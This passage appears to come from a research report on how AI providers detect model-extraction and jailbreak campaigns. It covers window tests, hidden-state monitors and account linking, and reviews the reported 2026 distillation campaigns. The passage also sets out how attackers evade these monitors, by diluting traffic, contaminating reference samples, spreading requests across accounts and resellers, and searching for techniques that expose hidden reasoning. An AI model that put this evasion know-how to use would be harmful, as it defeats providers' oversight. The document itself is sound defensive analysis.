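They first turn every request into an embedding. A function called a kernel then scores how similar two embeddings are, from nearly 0 for distant ones to 1 for identical ones. With *x* and *x*′ as two different requests from the window, and *y* and *y*′ as two from the benign sample,

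MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The first two terms measure how similar the requests are within each batch, and the last measures how similar they are between the two batches. If both batches come from the same mix of traffic, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero.

For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, the kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2), and the benign sample is 0 and 1. A window with requests at 0.5 and 1.5 gives an estimate of about −0.3, which is possible because the estimate can be negative when batches are alike. A window with requests at 3 and 4 gives about 1.1. The two requests in each window are equally far apart, so the estimates differ only because of the comparison with the benign sample.

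The defender needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold:

1. Draw 1,000 pairs of batches from past benign traffic and compute MMD² for each pair.
2. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 5% of these benign comparisons exceed.
3. Compare each new window with 20 benign batches, average the 20 results, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

With a single benign batch in the third step, this rule flagged 5.3% of benign windows, close to the 5% one might expect. Averaging over 20 batches reduced the rate to 0.3%, because an average varies less than the single comparisons that set the threshold. Averaging over five batches worked just as well and took less time.

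#### Results on fourteen pairs of traffic

The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and normal traffic. The attack requests came from four published families of extraction attack and included medical questions, questions wrapped in a fixed template, and text based on Wikipedia. The normal requests came from collections such as film reviews, news articles, reading questions and medical chats. Each window held 1,500 requests, and attackers supplied anywhere from none to all of them.

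They ran the same test on other detectors, after adapting them to text embeddings and setting their thresholds from benign traffic. One of these, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far requests lie from the center of benign traffic, adjusted for that traffic's normal spread. Another, CAP, was originally a defense that alters a model's answers, but they used only its measure of how widely requests range over different subjects.

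| Detector | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack requests | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack requests, but it also flagged one in seven benign windows. A service with 100 million requests a day fills about 67,000 windows of this size, so that rate would produce more than 9,000 false alarms daily. MMD's false alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 200, which a team of reviewers might manage.

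Detection rates also varied widely around the 59.0% average. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window of the attack that wrapped its questions in a template, but only 4% of windows in two of the pairs that used Wikipedia text. In those two pairs, the normal traffic consisted of questions about Wikipedia passages. MMD detects an unusual mix of subjects and styles, so it has little to detect when attackers and customers send similar text.

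The low false-positive rate is probably optimistic for a public service. The benign windows in each pair came from the same collection as the reference, in random order, whereas real traffic changes with the time of day, the school calendar and the news. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the test on real weekly chat traffic and got a false-positive rate of 11.6% at a nominal rate of 1%.

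### Window size and dilution

A detector that checks one request at a time can catch more attacks only by accepting more false positives. A window test can also catch more by collecting more requests before deciding. In tests on five of the pairs, with attackers supplying 5% of requests, Liu and colleagues detected 1.2% of windows of 100 requests and 74.4% of windows of 1,500. The false-positive rate never rose above 1.2%. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection in the larger windows from 74.4% to 83.6%, but also raised false positives from zero to 1.6%.

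Small attack shares are hard to detect because the signal falls with the square of the share. If attackers supply a share *ρ* of a window, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times its value for pure attack traffic. The signal is therefore 1/100 of its full strength at a 10% share and 1/400 at 5%. Chance variation between benign batches shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of requests in each, so if the attackers halve their share, the defender needs a window about four times as large.

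Suppose an attacker sends 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily requests, or 0.2%. That is a 25th of the 5% share, so the window would have to be 625 times as large, or about 940,000 requests. The service receives that many in 14 minutes, but a test this sensitive would also flag the change in traffic when the school day starts in a large country. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) describes how tests for changes in data can generally raise false alarms over minor, harmless differences. It proposes checking whether the new batch contains more outliers than the old one, instead of whether the two differ at all. That would help detect attackers who send strange requests, but not those who send too many ordinary ones.

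Looking at narrower groups of traffic helps, as it does with counts of refusals. The same 200,000 requests could make up 10% or more of the traffic in one subject area or from accounts opened in the past month. Each group needs its own benign reference, and false alarms increase with the number of groups.

Attackers can also choose requests that resemble normal traffic. In an experiment with film reviews, Liu and colleagues simulated two attackers who chose their requests to evade the detector. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% for one and 78% for the other, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. Choosing requests this way also reduced the accuracy of the attackers' copies from 76% to 67%. The researchers tried only these two strategies on one task and expect that stronger attackers could do better.

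### From an alarm to an account

An alarm on mixed traffic doesn't identify the account or the request that caused it. If 5% of the requests in a window of 1,500 are attacks, 75 come from the attacker and 1,425 from other people. If the service blocked the whole window, it would refuse 19 legitimate requests for each attack request.

The service could instead give each account its own windows, so that an alarm would point to one customer. But a customer who sends 50 requests a day takes a month to fill a window of 1,500, and an attacker with thousands of accounts may never need to fill one. Smaller windows fill sooner, but with windows of 100 requests the test missed nearly every diluted attack. The test is therefore most useful on individual accounts for heavy users and on pooled traffic for everyone else.

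After an alarm on pooled traffic, an operator could repeat the test, leaving out one account's requests at a time, and see when the score drops. This would quickly expose a single account that had sent all 75 attack requests. If the requests had come from 75 different accounts, leaving out any one account would lower the score by less than 3%, too little to distinguish from chance.

The alarm is still useful if it leads the service to look harder at the accounts in the window. In the earlier example of 100 probers among 10 million accounts, even odds required a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. If 5% of the requests in a window are attacks, the odds for a request picked at random are 1 to 19, so a likelihood ratio of 19 is enough for even odds. Evidence too weak to justify a review on an ordinary day, such as a slightly unusual template or a recently opened account, could then be worth following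 up. This holds only if the alarm is genuine and the estimate of the attacker's share is roughly right.

### Jailbreaks hidden in ordinary traffic

Extraction requests change the mix of subjects in traffic, and a text embedding reflects that well. But jailbreak attempts might be a very small part of traffic and cover many subjects, so *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* instead compares a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. A provider that runs its own model can record these states.

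Like the MMD detector, this test needs only a reference free of attacks. It adapts to each new batch by selecting the features of the hidden states that best separate that batch from the reference, so attackers have no fixed rule to avoid. On the llama3-jailbreaks collection, it detected attacks significantly better than standard tests that compare two batches.

It also returns the features that revealed the attack, so an analyst knows what kind of prompt to look for in the batch. In the llama3-jailbreaks data, these features split the jailbreaks into those that placed the harmful request in an elaborate setting and those that asked directly. The two groups differed from benign traffic in almost unrelated ways, so a monitor built around a single internal signal of refusal could easily miss one of them. Both patterns also occurred in benign prompts, which means an analyst can use the features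 to narrow the search but can't treat every matching prompt as an attack.

### When ordinary traffic changes

A reference sample goes out of date as customers find new uses for a model. Liu and colleagues recommend updating it regularly, but each update may add requests from an attacker who is already using the model. They measured the effect by mixing attack requests into the reference sample.

| Attack requests in the reference | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack requests flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
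| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If the reference contains attack requests, a window with the same share of them looks normal and a clean window looks abnormal. An attacker who keeps sending requests while the provider collects its reference can therefore hide the campaign and overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Even 1% contamination of the reference halved detection of windows with a 5% share of attack requests. A provider can limit the damage by keeping an older, trusted sample alongside the current one. If a window looks normal against one sample but not the other, either customers have changed or someone has contaminated the newer sample, and a person has to find out which.

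#### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Attacks also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects about 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 dated benign prompts from ten months of 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the classifier on its own labels for each week's new prompts, without anyone checking those labels. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining every week on labels written by people.

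The method works if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the current classifier to recognize most of them. The data made this easier, because 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn repeatedly from only 76 templates on a website and combined with different harmful requests. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. If the classifier mistakes an entirely new kind of jailbreak for a harmless prompt, the next round of training will reinforce the mistake.

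#### Looking for prompts that unlock many requests

Piet and colleagues added a second system for such cases, called active monitoring. It recognizes universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many different harmful requests, by their effect instead of their wording. When a prompt has drawn a harmful answer, a language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request. The monitor combines that part with ten known harmful requests of different types and counts how many types of harm appear in the answers. A universal jailbreak will produce several types, while a prompt that worked only once will produce one or none.

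At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier. But active monitoring did better on machine-generated jailbreaks unlike anything in the training data. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts, not to retrain the classifier automatically.

Active monitoring is designed to ignore all failed attempts, so it can detect a search only after the search has succeeded. It can do so even when the successful prompt came from an account with no refusals.

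#### Detecting a new method from a few prompts

A provider also wants to know early when attackers are using a method that is new to its classifier. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use a window of only ten prompts for this. For each new prompt and each known attack method, they calculate *p*, the share of the method's past prompts whose hidden states are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt's. If the new prompts come from a known method, −ln *p* averages about 1 for that method. The average is higher when they don't fit the method, because *p* is small; a typical *p* of 0.02 would give 3.9.

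For each known method, the detector averages −ln *p* over the ten prompts in the window. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method, and raises an alarm when this average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. An attacker who switches from one known method to another shouldn't cause an alarm, except perhaps briefly while the window contains prompts from both.

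The short window detected 45.8% of new methods, while a version that accumulated evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. However, an earlier method stops affecting the short window's results after 12 prompts. When the researchers added either version to two existing jailbreak defenses, this sent an additional 7 to 10 percentage points of otherwise successful attacks to stricter review before the model answered. Both versions assume that every prompt in the stream is an attack. A provider could run them on prompts that a classifier has already flagged, but not on ordinary traffic, because honest requests would also fit none of the known methods.

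## Linking accounts that belong to one campaign

If the 240 refusals in the earlier example had been spread evenly across 24 accounts instead of going to one, each account would have received ten, well short of the 19 needed for even odds of an attack in the counting illustration. A provider has to link the accounts to count their refusals together.

The best public evidence on linking accounts comes from distillation campaigns that providers reported in 2026. The attackers were trying to extract models and, with one exception described below, weren't trying to find out where the safeguards fail. The cases therefore show how a provider can connect thousands of accounts, but not what probing through failed attempts looks like when it is spread across that many.

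### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. According to Khilar, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts the same month. Just Security notes that Google's threat analysts had seen such attacks on its Gemini models increase over the preceding year.

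Anthropic then accused a fourth company, Alibaba. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The periods overlap only partly, so the traffic may have grown. But the total also rises when a provider links more accounts to a campaign, and it excludes any accounts the provider hasn't linked.

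Some of the September cases were relays, in which a company passes its own customers' requests to someone else's model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of programming tools. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude but didn't show them Claude's answers.

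The number of requests per account differed enormously between campaigns.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A monitor that checks each account separately could flag one that sends 860 requests a day, although some honest businesses send far more. An account that sends six a day would not stand out. At 860 requests a day, the rate of Alibaba's accounts, about 120 accounts could have sent the 100,000 prompts in Google's case in a single day.

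Some companies obtained conversations with AI models without sending the requests themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations. The people who typed those requests had ordinary purposes, so the requests contain no sign of extraction, and a provider can only look for signs of the reseller.

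On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the agencies accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies believe the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes so that no single one would detect them.

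### Signals that connect accounts

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request, as opposed to its text) and other technical traces. In some cases it also used information from partners who had seen the same actors on their own services. Each type of evidence can have an innocent explanation or fail.

| Signal | Reported example | Weakness |
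| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | Attackers also use stolen and virtual cards |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic | One company's scheduled jobs also run together |
| Network addresses | Anthropic found correlated addresses | Proxies hide the sender, and strangers share them |
| Request metadata | Details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Some resellers remove it |
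| Shared prompts | Alibaba's software added one fixed prompt to every request | Users of one application share a template too |
| Reaction to events | MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Honest customers also switch to new models |

The prompts in these campaigns looked harmless on their own. One type, in Anthropic's paraphrase, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Khilar thinks Alibaba's fixed prompt was the evidence that linked its accounts, but Anthropic mentions the prompt only when it explains how the campaign collected data.

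According to SecureWorld, the agencies' advisory also recommends that providers look for accounts with similar registration details, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and heavy use relative to the subscription price. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also lists single accounts used from many network addresses.

One matching detail is rarely enough to link two accounts, because a large service has so many pairs of accounts to compare. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If two unrelated accounts match on some detail one time in a million, about 50 million pairs will match by chance. If a second, equally rare and independent detail must also match, the number falls to about 50. But real details are seldom independent. A married couple may share both a payment card and a home network, and colleagues may share an office network,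 a working day and a prompt template.

#### Resellers in the middle

Network evidence often leads to a reseller instead of the attacker. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A single account may have many users. While investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a group of banned accounts also used. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

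Adding up failures across linked accounts can mislead when the accounts belong to a reseller. The total for a network of 20,000 accounts would combine one attacker's search with the innocent failures of thousands of unrelated customers, and it would quickly pass any fixed limit. The provider has to use network and payment evidence to find the group, then use the content of the requests to separate the customers within it. Requests that try many wordings of the same forbidden question probably come from one customer, even if they arrive through different accounts.

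An attacker's reaction to enforcement can also help link accounts to one campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A sudden rise in similar requests from other accounts just after a ban suggests that those accounts serve the same customer as the banned ones.

### How far to trust the attributions

All these attributions come from the providers and agencies that made the accusations. Anthropic sells a competing product. It expresses high confidence, but its accounts of the campaigns describe the evidence without giving records that an outsider could check. The agencies wrote that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

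The accused companies have mostly not answered. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax the day after the February accusations. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't reply to an inquiry outside office hours, according to 林's Taiwanese article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026).

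China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In an earlier statement about Moonshot, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

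Some criticism came from outside the government. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled an American model to build Kimi K3. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), from the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

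A defender can link accounts without knowing who is behind the campaign. To add up refusals across accounts, a service only needs to know that the accounts act together, which takes much less evidence than naming the company or government responsible.

### A campaign that tested safeguards

Anthropic's September report describes something close to safeguard mapping. Claude normally gives users only a summary of its internal reasoning. An unnamed AI lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which ones would reveal the full reasoning. The safeguards stopped the vast majority. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger distillation campaign.

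This was a jailbreak search in the sense used here. Most requests failed in the period before the damaging part, so a provider that noticed the failures could have repaired the weak points first. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts sent the 12,000 requests, or whether it noticed them before the larger campaign began. That many refusals with one aim would exceed any of the limits discussed earlier if they came from a single account, but would come to only two or three per account if spread over 5,000.

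According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards made the results worse, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. The failed attempts on Fable were in Anthropic's logs, but part of the successful extraction was in the other company's logs. Each company saw only part of the campaign, which supports the agencies' call for providers to share such information.

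### Looking for coordination in the requests alone

Khilar studied what a provider can learn from the text of requests when payments, network addresses and metadata reveal nothing. The resulting monitor runs once a week and looks for a group of accounts whose requests are unusual in the same way, compared with groups of ordinary users in past weeks.

#### From requests to a suspicious group

The monitor starts with a fingerprint of each account's subjects. It turns every request *x* into an embedding *φ*(*x*), and for a randomly chosen vector *ω* it computes

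*ρ*(*ω*) = sum of e^(−i *ω*·*φ*(*x*)) over the account's requests

Each term can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on where the request lies in the embedding space. When an account keeps returning to one subject, its arrows point roughly the same way and add up to a long arrow, whereas arrows from varied subjects mostly cancel. Ten identical requests add up to an arrow of length 10, while ten arrows in random directions typically add up to a length of about 3. The monitor repeats this for many values of *ω*, so the fingerprint covers many directions in the space.

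It then compares the fingerprint with recent traffic:

*y* = *Σ*^(−1/2) (*ρ* − *nμ*)/√*n*

where *n* is the account's number of requests, *μ* is the average arrow for one ordinary request over the preceding four weeks, and *Σ* describes how much such arrows normally vary. The result, *y*, shows how the account deviates from recent traffic and in which direction. An account that asks about a popular subject no more often than other people do has only a small, random deviation.

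Next, the monitor subtracts the average deviation of all accounts from each account's deviation, so that a news story everyone asks about doesn't make them all look coordinated. It then compares every pair of accounts to see whether they deviate in the same direction. Suppose each remaining deviation has only two numbers, and accounts A, B and C have (6, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 5). A and B deviate in exactly the same direction, so their similarity is 1, even though A's deviation is twice as large. A and C have a similarity of only 0.12.

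To group accounts by these similarities, the monitor gives each account a weight, chosen so that heavily weighted accounts are as similar to each other as possible. The weights form the top eigenvector of the table of similarities. The suspicious group is the smallest set of accounts that holds half the total weight. The table leaves out each account's similarity to itself, so one person who asks only about chemistry homework can't dominate the result. Khilar calls this version hollowed selection because it empties the table's diagonal.

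#### The score and its threshold

Some group will always come out on top, so the monitor needs a score to judge it. It measures how concentrated the group's requests are on a broad scale and on a fine scale, where 1 is the value for unrelated requests:

score = log(broad concentration) − log(fine concentration)

If a group's requests are eight times as concentrated as unrelated ones on the broad scale and twice as concentrated on the fine scale, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If an application sends near-copies of one template, both values might be 8, and the score would be 0. Accounts therefore score high when they concentrate on one subject without repeating themselves. Ordinary groups tend to contain many near-duplicates, which lowers their scores.

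The alarm threshold is the value that 99% of past weeks' scores stay below, and Khilar considers setting it the step most likely to go wrong. The monitor uses whole past weeks because simulating normal weeks by randomly mixing accounts from different weeks removes the coordination normally found among honest users, such as students with the same homework deadline, and makes the threshold too low. It compares each week with the traffic that preceded it because a threshold set once on early weeks raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, when the target was 1%. Processing one week of a few hundred accounts takes about 0.2 seconds on a single graphics chip.

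### The test on seventeen later weeks

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each network address as an account. The simulated attacker had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Each account sent about as many requests as a typical user, so none stood out by volume.

Khilar designed and adjusted the monitor using conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. In one comparison on the last 24 weeks of that period, the original version of the monitor detected 93% of campaigns made of generated math problems. Methods that evaluated accounts one at a time detected at most 1%. Maximum mean discrepancy, the window test described earlier, detected 60%, but with far more false alarms.

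A monitor tends to look better than it is on the weeks used to adjust it, so Khilar fixed the design and then ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised none without it. The table compares hollowed selection with two other versions. The original also uses the size of each deviation, and the other examines up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

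| | Original version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks without a campaign flagged | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign mixed with ordinary requests caught | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be least detectable caught | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Other runs of the frozen test gave between 50% and 96% instead of 57%, depending on the simulated campaign, the embedding model and how many accounts the monitor examined. Hollowed selection does better on mixed campaigns because ordinary requests shrink an attacker's deviation without changing its direction. The 4% for the least detectable campaign is barely above the false-alarm rate.

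Seventeen weeks is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate near 2%. Khilar drew several sets of accounts from each week, but sets from the same week aren't independent. If 17 independent weeks had produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Even at 1.9% a week, a provider has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks.

#### How long detection takes

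A provider can reduce false alarms by collecting evidence over several weeks. If *D* measures how strongly one week of a campaign differs from an ordinary week, the best possible test with false-alarm rate *α* needs on average about

ln(1/*α*)/*D* weeks

With *α* at 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so a campaign with a *D* of 1.5 takes about three weeks to detect and one with a *D* of 0.3 takes about fifteen. An attacker who imitates ordinary users imperfectly gains time, but a provider that keeps monitoring will eventually detect the campaign. This assumes that the campaign continues unchanged and that the weeks are independent.

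Khilar also ran a practical version of this test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. On the later weeks, it took three weeks to catch plain campaigns, while the simple weekly alarm took one. Extraction is already happening during those weeks. In a separate experiment, a small model that scored 3.5% on a school math test gained 8.8 percentage points from one week of the campaign's requests and 12.7 from three weeks.

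### Honest groups that look like campaigns

The monitor detects coordinated interest in a subject, whatever the reason. Khilar simulated an honest team that used ten accounts to run a model through a set of school math problems, as companies do when they compare models. The three versions flagged this team in 87%, 100% and 97% of the later weeks, about the same rates as for the plain extraction campaign. When the team used three accounts, hollowed selection flagged it in 34% of weeks, but the other two versions flagged it in about 90%.

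When honest groups behave exactly like a campaign, no monitor that uses only the requests can do well. Suppose such a group appears in a share *π* of ordinary weeks. The monitor raises an alarm in those weeks as often as it would for a real campaign, so its false-alarm rate is at least *π* times its detection rate. If the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of at most *α*, then

detection rate ≤ *α*/*π*

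If the false-alarm rate *α* is 1% and an honest group of this type appears in one week out of five (*π* = 0.20), the monitor can catch at most 0.01/0.20 = 5% of campaigns. Doubling the false-alarm rate raises the limit to 10%. On a large service, such a group might appear every week (*π* = 1), and the monitor could then catch a campaign no more often than it raises a false alarm. With *α* at 1%, the formula sets no limit if the group appears in fewer than one week in a hundred.

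The result resembles Sun and colleagues' proof about attackers whose accounts a service can't link. The limit applies only if the honest group and the campaign match in all the data available to the monitor. A provider that knows which customers run evaluations, or recognizes the questions of a public test, could exclude those requests and lower *π*. It would then have to keep attackers from getting the same exemption.

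Coordination among honest accounts also changes over time. In the weeks Khilar used for design, the strongest pattern shared by ordinary accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in randomly shuffled data, but in the later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong. A campaign that stood out in the earlier weeks might not have stood out later, so Khilar advises providers to measure this ratio on their own traffic before relying on such a monitor.

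### Where the monitor fails

#### Few attackers among many accounts

The simulated attackers made up 14% to 50% of the observed accounts, a far larger share than on a real service. Fifty accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. Even the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would be 0.24% of a service with 10 million.

When attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer, every version of the detector Khilar tested either missed the campaigns or raised too many false alarms. In one experiment, the original version's detection rate fell from 100% to zero as the attackers' share fell from 20% to 0.5%. The attackers' accounts would still have passed the threshold at every size if scored as a group, but the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts to score. Examining up to 20 groups largely solved that problem when Khilar set the thresholds with knowledge of the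 test weeks. With thresholds a provider could set in advance, the false-alarm rate was 5% at best, five times the target.

As with counts and window tests, it might help to limit the monitor to a narrower population, such as accounts that use known resellers or, in a jailbreak search, only refused requests. Khilar tested neither, and all the simulated attackers wanted answers to train a model on, so we don't know how well the monitor would find people who are mapping a safeguard.

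The monitor is more useful when the provider can still link some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of the accounts, a search for others that deviated in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. This is the best case, because Khilar assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and again set the thresholds with knowledge of the answer. The monitor can also give investigators a starting point for linking accounts. When the original version raised an alarm on the design weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were attackers, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign. An investigator could then look for other accounts with the same payment details.

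#### Gradual change

The monitor's baseline for normal activity comes from past weeks, so a slowly growing campaign becomes part of that baseline. When Khilar simulated this on the later weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 80% to 2% for the original version, and from 89% to zero for the version with up to 20 groups. A threshold at the 99th percentile is especially fragile because once more than 1% of the past weeks contain the campaign, the campaign's own scores can set the threshold.

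Liu and colleagues' window test had the same weakness, and the same precaution, keeping an older reference, applies here. Khilar also recommends checking how far the threshold has moved, and leaves a defense that reliably prevents the problem to future work.

#### Relays of real requests

Any monitor that uses only the requests may be unable to detect relays. An attacker without customers has to find or write requests that are useful for training and similar to those of real users, and Khilar's simulated attackers had trouble getting enough of them. A relay, which forwards its customers' requests, has an unlimited supply. If each relaying account looks like an ordinary user, the *α*/*π* limit applies with a high *π*, since ordinary users are always present.

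Real relays may be less perfect than that. An account that carries several customers' conversations might switch between subjects, languages or writing styles more than one person would, and a relay that forwards only difficult requests would have an unusual mix of requests. Khilar didn't simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic had evidence beyond the requests themselves, because it traced them to a proxy network whose accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

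### Slowing one group to see whether another reacts

All the monitors above depend on past traffic, which changes over time and which attackers can influence. Khilar proposes a test that depends instead on the provider's random choices. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether other accounts become busier in those periods. If they do, the two groups probably share their work.

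Suppose the provider slows one group of accounts in six of twelve weeks, chosen at random from the 924 possible sets of six. The provider measures how much the other group's traffic rose in those weeks, then calculates the same figure for every other possible set. If the two groups are unrelated, the chosen set has only a 1 in 924 chance of giving the largest rise. Holidays, news events and growth in the number of users don't invalidate this calculation, because the provider chose the weeks at random.

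The test fits the behavior in the reported campaigns. Alibaba moved its traffic after a ban, and the agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when one is blocked. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved work to other accounts when it was slowed. It wouldn't catch a campaign that waited instead, or one whose other accounts were with a different provider.

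Honest companies also move work to another account when one becomes slow. The test flagged a simulated honest team that did this in 82% to 98% of runs, so a positive result links accounts without showing that they do anything wrong. The test also requires the provider to give worse service to everyone in the suspicious group, including any honest customers, and its twelve weekly periods take almost three months.

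## What monitoring requests cannot achieve

A provider may be unable to link some accounts even after trying every method. Sun and colleagues studied what a defender can do in that situation against decomposition attacks, in which the attacker combines the answers to acceptable requests. They assumed the defender had every advantage except knowing who combines the answers, so the limits they found also apply to any defender who knows less.

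The study covers tasks that meet three conditions. The service refuses a direct request for the task, the attacker's own model can't complete the task without help, and the task splits into two or more pieces, each of which the service should provide when asked. The ideal defender sees the full history of requests from all accounts, including timing and routing, and knows which accounts the service can link and exactly which piece each request would provide. It has unlimited memory and computing power. Its only constraint is that it must allow or block each request before answering it, without seeing later ones.

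Honest users ask for the same pieces for their own projects. We call these matched requests, and the denial rate is the share of them that a defender blocks.

### Two worlds with identical logs

Suppose a harmful program has three pieces, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts could all belong to an attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary projects. If the text, order, timing and account details are the same in both cases, any rule that uses only the logs makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, the attacker completes the program, while the strangers do not.

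If an attacker and innocent users would produce the same logs, further analysis of those logs can't distinguish them. The service could compute embeddings, use a stronger model to judge the requests, or inspect its own draft answers, but the results would be the same in either case. To tell the cases apart, the service would need independent evidence, such as a verified identity or a record of what someone later did with the answers.

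This argument proves that the logs can be identical, not that they usually are. Real attackers may reveal themselves through timing or wording, and the ideal defender can use these clues. For their numerical limits, Sun and colleagues therefore add the stronger assumption that, given everything the defender can see, the attacker's request for a piece is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece.

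### The cost of stopping a split task

If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the best any defender can do is

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

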